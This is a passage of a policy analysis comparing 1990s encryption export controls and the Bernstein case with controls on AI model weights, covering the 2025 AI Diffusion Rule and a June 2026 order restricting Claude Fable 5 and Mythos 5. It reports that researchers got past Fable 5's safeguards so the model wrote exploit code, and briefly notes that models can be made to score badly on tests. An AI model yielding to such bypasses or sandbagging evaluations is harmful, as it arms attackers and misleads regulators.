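These speeds overstate how fast ordinary hardware was improving, because they rose partly as more volunteers joined and EFF designed its own chips. According to IEEE's *Minimal key lengths for symmetric ciphers for commercial security* (1996), seven cryptographers hired by the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, recommended keys of at least 75 bits for immediate use and 90 bits for protection over the next 20 years. The extra 15 bits allow for search speeds doubling every 16 months, which is a better guide to the rate of improvement. At that rate, a 40-bit key gave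 about a fiftieth as much protection at the start of 2000 as it had in July 1992.

If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold a year, a compute threshold for AI models would go out of date about twice as fast as the encryption limit did, losing the equivalent of 1.6 bits a year compared with 0.75. The 40-bit encryption limit became stricter over time because faster computers weakened the encryption it allowed, so industry pressed the government to raise it. A compute threshold would instead become laxer as algorithms improve, so a government would have to lower it, probably against the industry's wishes.

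### Costs and liberalisation

Foreign customers of American companies got weaker products. Browser makers shipped export versions that could switch to 128-bit encryption only on approved websites, which were at first limited to financial institutions. Goldberg argued that the restrictions often hurt Americans too, because they kept companies from deploying stronger security across the internet.

American companies also risked losing sales. EFF cited a December 1997 count by the security company Trusted Information Systems, which found DES in 466 American and 281 foreign products. Customers abroad could therefore buy 56-bit encryption from foreign suppliers. The count does not measure lost sales, but it suggests that the limit restricted American suppliers more than it restricted the supply of encryption.

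The export limit probably did little to delay the foreign militaries, terrorists and drug smugglers the State Department worried about, because they could buy a foreign product or write their own program from a published cipher. It probably did more to delay the spread of strong encryption among ordinary users, who used whatever encryption came with their software.

New rules on 14 January 2000 largely ended the policy. They exempted publicly available encryption source code from licensing, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Browser makers stopped shipping weak export versions. Peter Trei, who helped design RSA's contests, thought the contests had been important in bringing about the change. The government was also facing a lawsuit it might well have lost.

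### Bernstein v. United States

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle. It built a cipher from a *one-way hash function*, a common tool that condenses data and is very hard to reverse. American rules controlled the export of ciphers but not of hash functions, and Bernstein wanted to show that the distinction was absurd. His program, which filled fewer than four printed pages, left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone supplied one.

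In 1992 Daniel Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish his encryption program, Snuffle. Officials replied that he needed one for both the program and the academic paper that explained it. He sued in February 1995, and that June the department conceded that he could publish the paper without a licence. A district court ruled in his favour in 1996. The government then moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department under similar rules, and in 1997 the court ruled against those too.

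Under the Commerce Department's rules, people could export source code printed in a book without a licence, but they needed one to export the same code on a disk or post it online where foreigners could download it. EFF therefore published its machine's design only on paper. The district judge, Marilyn Patel, said the exception for print "makes little or no sense", according to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment site.

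On 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld Patel's ruling by two to one in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The majority held that the licensing rules were a *prior restraint*, meaning that they required people to get official permission before speaking. American courts presume that prior restraints violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

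The judges first had to decide whether source code is expression. They reasoned that people write it for other people to read, and that cryptographers use it to state ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government replied that source code can also control a computer. The majority answered that having a practical function does not remove the protection expression would otherwise have.

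The panel then examined the licensing procedure. Officials could refuse any export they considered inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". They had to decide within 90 days or refer the application to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants could not appeal a refusal to a court. *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case on film censorship, requires that any restraint last only a short, fixed period and that a court review it promptly. It also requires the censor to go to court and justify the restraint. The encryption rules failed the first two requirements, so the panel did not decide whether the third applied.

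Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics sometimes use source code to express ideas, but argued that most people want encryption code so they can run it. He considered exporting it more like supplying a tool than speaking.

The majority stressed that its ruling was narrow. It did not hold that all software is expressive, and it gave no opinion on *object code*, the machine-readable instructions that a computer produces from source code. It also did not have to consider whether publishing Snuffle would immediately endanger national security, because the government had not argued that it would.

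The Ninth Circuit withdrew this narrow ruling on 30 September 1999, when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel (*Daniel Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the appeals court returned the case to Patel in April 2000, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. She dismissed it in 2003, after the government said it would no longer try to enforce parts of the rules (McCullagh, 2003). *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), a legal blog post, accused the government of "strategic amelioration of rules whenever they looked about to be struck down".

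The Supreme Court never considered the question. Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The decision binds only federal courts in the Sixth Circuit's region.

### Are model weights speech?

Bernstein's best argument, that people write and read source code, applies less well to model weights, which people do not write one by one and can barely interpret. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, therefore argues that weights work mainly as instructions to a machine.

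Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reach a similar conclusion. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, which engineers write in readable text and discuss with one another, but probably not the weights. They compare weights to object code. The Ninth Circuit panel left open whether object code is protected, although Mark and Scher say the court declined to protect it. The comparison is still sensible, but it has less support in precedent than they suggest.

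Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that the First Amendment protects what AI models produce, because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source and because developers make editorial choices when they select training data and set a model's goals and guardrails. If courts agree, a developer could argue that a ban on releasing a model suppresses everything the model might produce. This argument is stronger against a rule about what models may output than against a rule about who may have a copy of the weights, especially if the public can still use the model through an API.

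A challenger could also try to show that researchers use weights to communicate. The Bernstein panel relied on cryptographers' declarations about how they used source code, and the government did not rebut those declarations. AI researchers share weights so that others can test their findings, but a court might regard this as sharing equipment.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. This is sensible, because a constitutional defect in one part of the system can lead a court to strike down the rest. The Bernstein panel found that it could not separate the rules on source code from those on encryption devices and technology, so it upheld a ruling against all of them.

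### When a licence is a prior restraint

A company that sends closed weights to its own data centre abroad is not publishing them, so requiring a licence for the transfer probably raises few free speech problems. But anyone abroad can download open weights once they are posted, so an export control on them would also govern their publication in the United States. If weights are protected speech, Mark and Scher would classify a licence requirement for posting them as an administrative prior restraint, which is lawful with adequate safeguards.

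A government order to keep training methods secret would be much harder to defend in court. Mark and Scher call the classification of AI research a classic prior restraint, which the government can justify only by showing that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. One district court accepted that argument in the hydrogen bomb case over *The Progressive*, but the court knew what such a bomb could do. Mark and Scher doubt that speculation about future AI would be enough. The Bernstein panel warned that blocking scientific ideas, as opposed to products, would restrict speech at the core of what the First Amendment protects. A developer's own decision to keep its methods secret does not raise this First Amendment problem.

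The government could win a case about model weights even if courts treat the weights as speech. Mark and Scher point to *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on aiding designated terrorist groups, even by training them in conflict resolution. The government did not have to prove that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think this reasoning could extend to a model that helps people make biological weapons. They also think some courts may find the risk of losing control of AI too abstract. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) is less optimistic, seeing only a narrow path to federal regulation of open-weight models.

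### What a licensing system would need

Mark and Scher add clear criteria to the three *Freedman* safeguards. The encryption rules are a useful guide to what can go wrong.

| Safeguard | Encryption rules in the 1990s | A possible rule for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clear criteria | "National security and foreign policy interests" | A published threshold, and test results that would justify refusal |
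| Prompt decision | 90 days, or no limit after referral to the president | A short deadline that officials cannot extend by referral |
| Review by a court | None | A fast appeal, with closed hearings for secret evidence |
| Burden on the government | Officials could refuse without going to court | The government proves the danger |

With a compute threshold such as 10^26 FLOP, developers would know which models need a licence, but officials would still need a clear test for refusing one. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the Trump administration has not published its current framework for AI models, so it is unclear even which models the framework covers.

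Controls that rely on the existing export system may also lack court review. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) noted that courts almost never reviewed export licensing decisions unless someone claimed a violation of constitutional rights. Congress could pass a new law allowing appeals.

Fast reviews would matter more for AI models than they did for encryption. DeepSeek matched o1 in about four months, so a 90-day review could take up most of a developer's lead. A shorter deadline would leave officials little time to test a model thoroughly.

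### Where the comparison with encryption fails

Anyone with a published cipher and an ordinary computer could write strong encryption software. Most people given a complete description of how a frontier model was trained would still lack the data, staff and tens of thousands of chips needed to repeat the training. A government can therefore control a frontier model while its developer holds the only copies, which it could never do with a published cipher. It loses that option when the developer posts the weights, although Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

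Training methods are much more like encryption than model weights are. Any team with a strong base model can cheaply apply the method DeepSeek published for R1. An export control on a published method would have the same practical weakness as the 40-bit limit, and it would be harder to defend legally than a control on weights.

Encryption and AI models also pose different risks. Strong encryption mainly protects its user, and the government objected because it wanted to read certain people's messages. A model that helps someone build a biological weapon endangers other people. The government therefore has a better reason to restrict such a model than it had to restrict Snuffle, provided it can show that the model has that capability.

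## The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule: a compute threshold for exporting weights

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The framework tightened the rules on chips and created a new export classification, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Exporting these weights would require a licence, as exporting encryption above a numerical threshold once had. This was the first American export control on model weights. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework.

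So nobody knows how well the control would have worked. But anyone writing a compute threshold for weights has to settle the same details, and China's draft controls of October 2026 reuse the 10^26 figure.

### How the rule counted operations

BIS chose a threshold of 10^26 training operations because weaker models were already stored worldwide and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would have achieved nothing. Government experts expected the next generation, trained with about 10^26 operations, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. BIS knew of no open-weight model above that level.

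The compute count included pre-training and all later training, such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and preparing data. A technical note derives the six-times rule for estimating training compute. When a simple network processes one item of training data, it performs two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find how to adjust the parameters takes four more operations per parameter, so training *N* parameters on *D* items of data takes 6*ND* operations in total.

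Another note dealt with *synthetic data*, which one model writes and another learns from. Without this note, a developer could have trained a very large model, used it to write training data for a smaller one, and exported the smaller one freely. The note applied if more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model. The developer then had to add the operations used to generate that data to the model's total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add all the operations used to train it as well.

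Suppose a developer trains a small model with 4 × 10^25 operations, mostly on text generated by a larger model whose weights are unpublished and whose training took 7 × 10^25 operations. The small model counts as at least 1.1 × 10^26 and needs a licence. If the larger model's weights are public, the small model counts as little more than 4 × 10^25 and does not need one. The provision was a sensible response to distillation in principle, but a company that distils a rival's model through an API usually cannot know how much compute the rival used, so it could not calculate the total for its own model.

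The rule treated fine-tuning differently depending on the starting model. Fine-tuning a closed model simply added to its total. A developer who started from published weights could add up to 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or a quarter of the compute needed to match the best open model if that was more, and keep the result private without needing a licence. (The rule's introduction gives the fixed allowance as 2 × 10^25, but the control list itself has the higher figure.)

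### Who needed a licence

The licence requirement applied worldwide, with an exception for companies based in allied countries. The exception covered companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in the United States or one of 18 listed places: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. These companies could receive controlled weights without a licence if they kept them in a facility that met BIS's security conditions and was not in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

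Companies from everywhere else faced a presumption of denial. BIS said it was this strict because a terrorist group that obtained the weights once might have the model's full capabilities permanently, and because weights are so easy to copy that a single leak would be hard to contain.

The rule added no restrictions on API access, so a company in India or Brazil could still have used the most capable American models over the internet. It also required no deemed export licence for permanent employees of companies based in the United States or the 18 listed places, so a Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of an American laboratory could work with the weights without a licence. This exemption avoided dividing research teams by nationality, but it left companies responsible for protecting the weights against insiders.

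BIS also claimed authority over models trained abroad. American export law has long covered some foreign products made with American technology, under a *foreign direct product rule*. BIS applied this approach to model weights by treating them as the product of the data centre where they were trained. If the data centre used chips or servers under American export control, the weights came under American jurisdiction wherever the developer was based, and they remained there even after further training on other chips.

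A French company that trained a large closed model in France on Nvidia chips would therefore have needed an American licence or the allied exception to send the weights abroad. The same rule covered a Chinese company using Nvidia chips in China, though BIS would have had little chance of detecting a transfer inside China, and even less of stopping it.

A foreign company might also have rented computing power in the United States through an American subsidiary and then sent the trained weights home. BIS told cloud providers to treat the training of a controlled model for such a customer as a warning sign and to ask whether the customer meant to export the model, because a provider that ignored the risk could be liable for assisting a violation.

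### The two exclusions for open models

BIS excluded published weights because it judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models outweighed their risks. Small research groups use them to study safety and build defences, and small companies have built leading translation tools on them. BIS also thought that open models were weaker than the best closed ones, partly because their developers used less compute and partly because developers of closed models had better secret methods. It said the government would keep monitoring the risks.

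The other exclusion was for closed models that open ones had overtaken. BIS reasoned that nobody who can download a better model has an incentive to steal a worse one. But the control list did not compare the two models' capabilities directly. It asked how many operations a developer would need, using the most efficient published methods, to train a model that matched the best open one on a range of common benchmarks. Call that number *O*. A closed model needed a licence only if its own training compute was at least

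max(10^26, *O*).

BIS added that *O* should not fall when algorithms improve. The effective threshold could therefore go up but never down.

This exclusion would have weakened the control as developers released larger open models. Suppose the leading closed developers multiply their training compute by four each year, and matching the best open model takes as much compute as they used a year earlier. Once *O* has passed 10^26, only closed models within a factor of four of the largest need a licence. That range shrinks to a factor of two if open models are six months behind, and to a factor of 1.4 if they are three months behind. If open models catch up completely, almost no closed models need a licence, even if every frontier model takes 10^27 operations to train.

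This is a reasonable way to avoid pointless licences, since a licence requirement does little good if a foreign buyer can download something equally capable. But the rule also meant that a Chinese company could have removed American models from American export control by posting its own weights. Averages across benchmarks can also hide the capabilities that matter most. A closed model might be worse than the best open one at mathematics and general knowledge but better at designing a virus, and BIS's formula did not account for this.

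### Four models under the rule

| Model | Licence to export the weights? |
|---|---|
| Closed, 5 × 10^25 operations | No |
| Closed, 2 × 10^26, better than every open model | Yes, in nearly all cases |
| Closed, 2 × 10^26, worse than one open model | Depends on the compute needed to match the open model |
| Open-weight, 3 × 10^26 | No |

The closed model at 5 × 10^25 operations is below the threshold, so it is not controlled, even if clever methods have made it the most capable model in the world. It would need a licence only if the provision on synthetic data raised its total above 10^26.

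The leading closed model, trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, is the kind of model the rule was meant to control. Its developer could send the weights to a British company's secure data centre in London or São Paulo without a licence. An application to send them to a Brazilian company in either city would face a presumption of denial, though that company could still buy API access.

The closed model that has fallen behind an open one is the difficult case. According to the rule's introduction, BIS meant to exclude models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model", which would exempt this one. But under the control list's formula, the result depends on *O*. If matching the open model would take 3 × 10^26 operations with published methods, the closed model is exempt. If the open developer found and published a method that needs only 4 × 10^25 operations, the closed model still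 needs a licence, although anyone can download a better model. An efficient open model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 would have had no effect on the threshold.

The open-weight model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations needs no licence once its developer has posted the weights, although sending them privately to a foreign company beforehand could require one. If matching that model takes 3 × 10^26 operations, its release also exempts every closed model trained with fewer. That would include the leading closed model at 2 × 10^26, even if better secret methods made it more capable than the open-weight model. An exporter could classify its own model using government guidance or ask BIS to decide, and asking would have been wise in a case like this.

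### Chip quotas and security conditions

The weight control was one part of a larger system. BIS left its chip rules for China and the other embargoed countries unchanged and gave companies based in the 18 allied places nearly free access to chips. It set limits for all other countries, a middle group that included India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland. The last column of the table gives these limits as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips, each with a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800.

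| Route for chips to the middle group | Limit in TPP | Roughly, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, per country for 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, if the country's government gave security assurances | Up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Approved data centre companies, per company per country | 633 million in early 2025, rising to 5.1 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |

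BIS set the limits for approved companies to keep their clusters about 12 months behind the size needed for the most advanced models. Cloud companies from the United States and the allied places could get a broader approval to build almost anywhere. In return, they had to keep at least 75% of their computing power within those places and could put no more than 7% in any single country outside them. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

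The quotas alone would not have kept countries below the weight threshold. A country that pooled its whole allocation of 50,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about two months, with the chips running at 40% of their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic. BIS therefore also restricted what people could do with the chips. Approved companies could not train a model covered by 4E091 outside the United States and the allied places, or rent computing power to a company based elsewhere to train one. They could fine-tune an existing controlled model, using up to a quarter as many operations as its original training took.

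The security conditions linked the two halves of the system, because they applied to approved data centres and to anyone receiving weights under the allied exception. They included:

- the US government's standards for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data, with a yearly check by an outside assessor
- storage of controlled weights on dedicated devices that no other organisation used
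- limits on how fast data could leave through any connection to the weights
- vetting of staff, and a programme to detect insiders who might steal or misuse a model

The limit on outgoing data was the condition best suited to protecting weights. If an attacker could extract the whole model through a connection within six months, the company had to replace that connection with a narrow, well-defined interface. Extracting a one-terabyte model in six months requires about 63 kilobytes a second, around one two-thousandth of the capacity of an ordinary gigabit line. A narrow interface can carry text answers to customers, but copying the model through it would take a long time.

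BIS did not say which attackers these measures were supposed to stop. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024) had proposed a scale of five security levels, each defined by the attacker it should be able to defeat.

| RAND security level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's approximate budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | $1,000 |
| 2 | Skilled professional looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
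| 3 | Criminal group or insider | $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operation by a leading state | $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | $1 billion |

The conditions on vetting, insiders and dedicated devices mostly address level 3 threats, and the limits on outgoing data would also help at higher levels. Together, these conditions were probably not enough to stop a determined operation by China, the main threat the framework was meant to counter. They also applied only to approved data centres and exported weights, so a developer that kept its weights on its own servers in the United States did not have to meet them, even though a spy could try to steal the weights there.

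BIS did little to protect training methods. It observed that architectures and supporting code are often public, or easier to reconstruct than new weights are to train. It did require approved data centres to give "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" the same high level of protection as weights, but this duty applied only to the storage site and did not stop an engineer who knew a technique from taking it elsewhere.

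### The case for joining the controls, and the objections

BIS argued that neither control would work well alone. If it controlled only chips, a rival could steal a trained model from a poorly guarded data centre abroad. The rival could also get around a control on weights alone by buying enough chips in a third country to train its own model. With both controls in place, someone who learned a model's architecture and code would still lack the weights and the thousands of chips needed to train a new set of weights. BIS also wanted time to study each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights spread worldwide.

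The logic is sound but limited. The pairing closed two routes, theft abroad and training on exported chips, but left API access, published methods and released weights open. In the delay formula, it aimed to keep *c*, the compute available to a restricted actor, small and to stop theft from reducing the delay to zero. It could not stop a foreign developer from releasing a comparable model.

Industry objected mainly to the chip quotas. According to TechRound's *US Scraps Biden Rule That Limited AI Chip Exports*, chip designers and cloud companies lobbied against the rule for months and warned that it would drive customers to Chinese suppliers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, complained in February 2025 that the rule put friendly countries such as Poland and Switzerland in the middle group. BIS had expected the paperwork to come to about 800 extra submissions. But the companies worried more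 that foreign customers would not plan around American chips if Washington could change the quota every year.

The weight control would have been less of a burden at first, because developers already kept their best weights private. The burden would have fallen on data centre companies in the middle group that wanted to host frontier models on their own machines. They would have had to leave that business to American and allied firms, or offer open models instead. Offering open models becomes more attractive as those models improve, so the warning about Chinese suppliers applies to some extent to models as well as chips.

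Anthropic supported the framework but asked BIS in April 2025 to lower the amount of computing power that a buyer in the middle group could import without a licence, because smugglers could exploit the exemption. With 1,700 H100s, one buyer would need nearly five years to perform 10^26 operations, but 30 front companies could gather enough chips to do it in two months. The case for tightening the control on weights is weaker. BIS could have dropped the exclusion for closed models that open models had overtaken, but that would have required more licences without keeping the capability from anyone who could download the open model. Controlling open weights as well would have raised the same free speech problems as the encryption cases.

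### Rescission without repeal

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule. It said the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements, according to CDO Magazine's *Commerce Department Pulls Plug on AI Chip Export Restrictions* (2025). Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply the rule. The department promised to publish a formal notice of rescission and later a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

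The rule's text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months, although many headlines treated the rule as gone. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the auditing agency of Congress, explains the difference. The Commerce Department wrote in one version of its press release that it had "announced" a rescission and in another that it had "initiated" one. It later told GAO that it had only begun the process. The rule was therefore still legally in effect in May 2026, although officials acted as if it did not exist.

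Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked GAO whether the department should have submitted its decision to Congress. The department replied that it was merely using its discretion over enforcement. GAO disagreed, because a blanket promise not to enforce a regulation changes companies' obligations in practice. It concluded that the policy was itself a rule, which the department had to send to Congress before it could take effect.

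BIS had tried to amend the text with a final rule, which it sent to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The regulatory agenda had described the plan as rescinding "portions" of the framework, so it was possible then that the weight control would survive.

The interim final rule on remote access to chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026, formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. It removed the control on weights, classification 4E091, outright. The classification had been in the regulations for 22 months, and the government had never enforced it. For chips, the new rule also restored earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries, as Morrison Foerster notes. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) described the change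 to investors as deregulation, which is only partly true for chips.

### Compute as a proxy for capability

BIS called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance because, for a given architecture, models trained with more compute usually perform better. It added that developers set a compute budget before they start training, and promised to consider better measures if they appeared. Compute also has an advantage over benchmark scores, because deliberately making a model score badly is easier than hiding a large training run.

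The weakness is in the words "for a given architecture", since developers keep changing their architectures, data and algorithms. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, for example, took more than eleven times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3, a roughly comparable model from the same year. Compute is therefore too crude a measure to rank such models by danger.

The threshold also goes out of date as methods improve. Even at threefold yearly progress, the compute needed for a given capability fell more than sevenfold between the rule's issue and its repeal. BIS had a mechanism for raising the threshold but none for lowering it.

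Post-training makes compute an even worse proxy for capability. The rule counted post-training operations the same as pre-training operations, although some improve a model far more, as DeepSeek's reasoning training showed with little compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that such training is worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. If so, a reasoning model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could match an older kind of model trained with 5 × 10^26 on suitable tasks, but only the older model would have needed a licence.

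The allowance for models built on published weights was particularly generous. At 2.5 × 10^25 operations, it was about 150 times the compute DeepSeek used for R1's reasoning stages. A company could have taken an open model, given it extensive secret post-training and exported the result freely, even if it was then better than every closed model. BIS wanted to protect ordinary fine-tuning, which takes far less compute, and a limit of 10^24 operations would probably have been enough for that.

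The rule did not count the compute used to run a model, although o1 became more accurate when given more of it. DeepSeek likewise raised R1-Zero's score on the AIME mathematics exam from 77.9% to 86.7% by having it answer each question many times and taking the most common answer. The same weights can therefore have quite different capabilities depending on how much hardware their owner can afford.

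Controlling chips alongside weights would limit what a thief could do with a stolen model. With only a few processors, a thief could ask the model one dangerous question and let it reason for a long time, but could not run thousands of copies to hack many targets or carry out research. Officials who test a model before deciding on a licence should also let it reason at length, because if they allow only short answers, they may underestimate what a well-equipped buyer could do with it.

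The compute threshold can also miss narrow models. In the rule's introduction, BIS warned that a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences could help someone make a weapon. Such a model can be useful with far less compute than a general chatbot. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but 4E091 had no equivalent.

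Compute was still a better measure for BIS's purpose than these examples suggest. BIS wanted to protect the weights of a few leading American developers, which tend to have both the largest budgets and some of the best methods. A high compute threshold will usually cover their models. It is much less likely to cover a capable model from a trailing developer that uses compute efficiently, so it is a poor basis for a rule meant to cover every dangerous model. A regulator could use compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which need a licence. In June 2026 the US government avoided choosing a threshold by issuing an order that named particular models.

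## The June 2026 order restricting Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department withdrew the order 18 days later. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The order treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, which went further than the AI Diffusion Rule, which had not restricted API access.

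### From launch to withdrawal

On 2 June President Trump issued an executive order on advanced AI. It directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework in which developers could give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release, according to S&P Global (2026). Developers and officials would also choose "trusted partners" to receive the models early. The order applied to "covered frontier models", which officials were to identify by benchmarking. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) judged that officials had almost certainly not finished the benchmarking when Commerce acted ten days later.

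Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use, and its classifiers (automated filters) blocked requests that looked like potentially harmful cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

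The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It was an *is-informed letter*, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for stated exports. Such letters take effect at once, without public consultation, and BIS had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick required a licence for exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). "Foreign person" covers anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including some Anthropic employees.

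In principle Anthropic could have kept serving Americans, but it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. More notice might not have solved the problem, because many people reach a model through another company's software. Greenberg Traurig points out that a business that had built Fable 5 into its internal tools would have had to find out which employees and contractors were foreign nationals.

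On 26 June Lutnick allowed a limited return of Mythos 5. His second letter waived the licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex and for their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Anthropic's foreign staff also regained access. Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the model with fewer safeguards returned first. This sequence makes sense if officials trusted a short list of known users more than Fable 5's filters.

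Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

### The dispute over the bypass

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon develops its own models, but it is also a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so its warning is hard to dismiss as an attack by a competitor.

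David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the government's account, which Rozenshtein (2026) summarises in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. He said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and described the export control as a last resort. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness".

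Anthropic has given the most detailed public account, but it had a stake in the matter because it was losing sales of its best model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, the company called the bypass narrow and said the government had provided only verbal evidence. It argued that recalling models over such findings would essentially halt new releases across the industry. It had already spent weeks testing the safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms, none of which had found a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

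After two more weeks of testing, Anthropic reported that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also write the same exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that the reported results gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have extracted from Fable 5. Anthropic's first statement had mentioned only the discovery of minor, known vulnerabilities, not the exploit code. Anthropic did not respond in either account to the claim that it had refused to withdraw the model.

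The government published less. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", and that the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was responsible for such assessments. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers considered the safeguards strong, even though the order treated them as inadequate.

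More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Defenders use the same abilities as attackers to find flaws before someone exploits them, so the shutdown took a tool away from them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the shutdown also weakened American allies' cyber capabilities.

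### What changed before the withdrawal

Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its account, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When Fable 5 blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Anthropic also made commitments about its future conduct, which Lutnick listed when he withdrew the order (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). It would look for security risks and report them, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic separately offered officials earlier access to its most capable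 models and computing power for government tests.

The new filter addressed the specific complaint. The commitments went much further by giving the government influence over models that Anthropic had not yet built. It is unclear whether the filter or the commitments mattered more to Commerce.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick's first legal ground was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The Act defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. The law firm Mayer Brown objects in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that Lutnick did not identify any item for which the two models were necessary. Commerce had also never treated a whole AI model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

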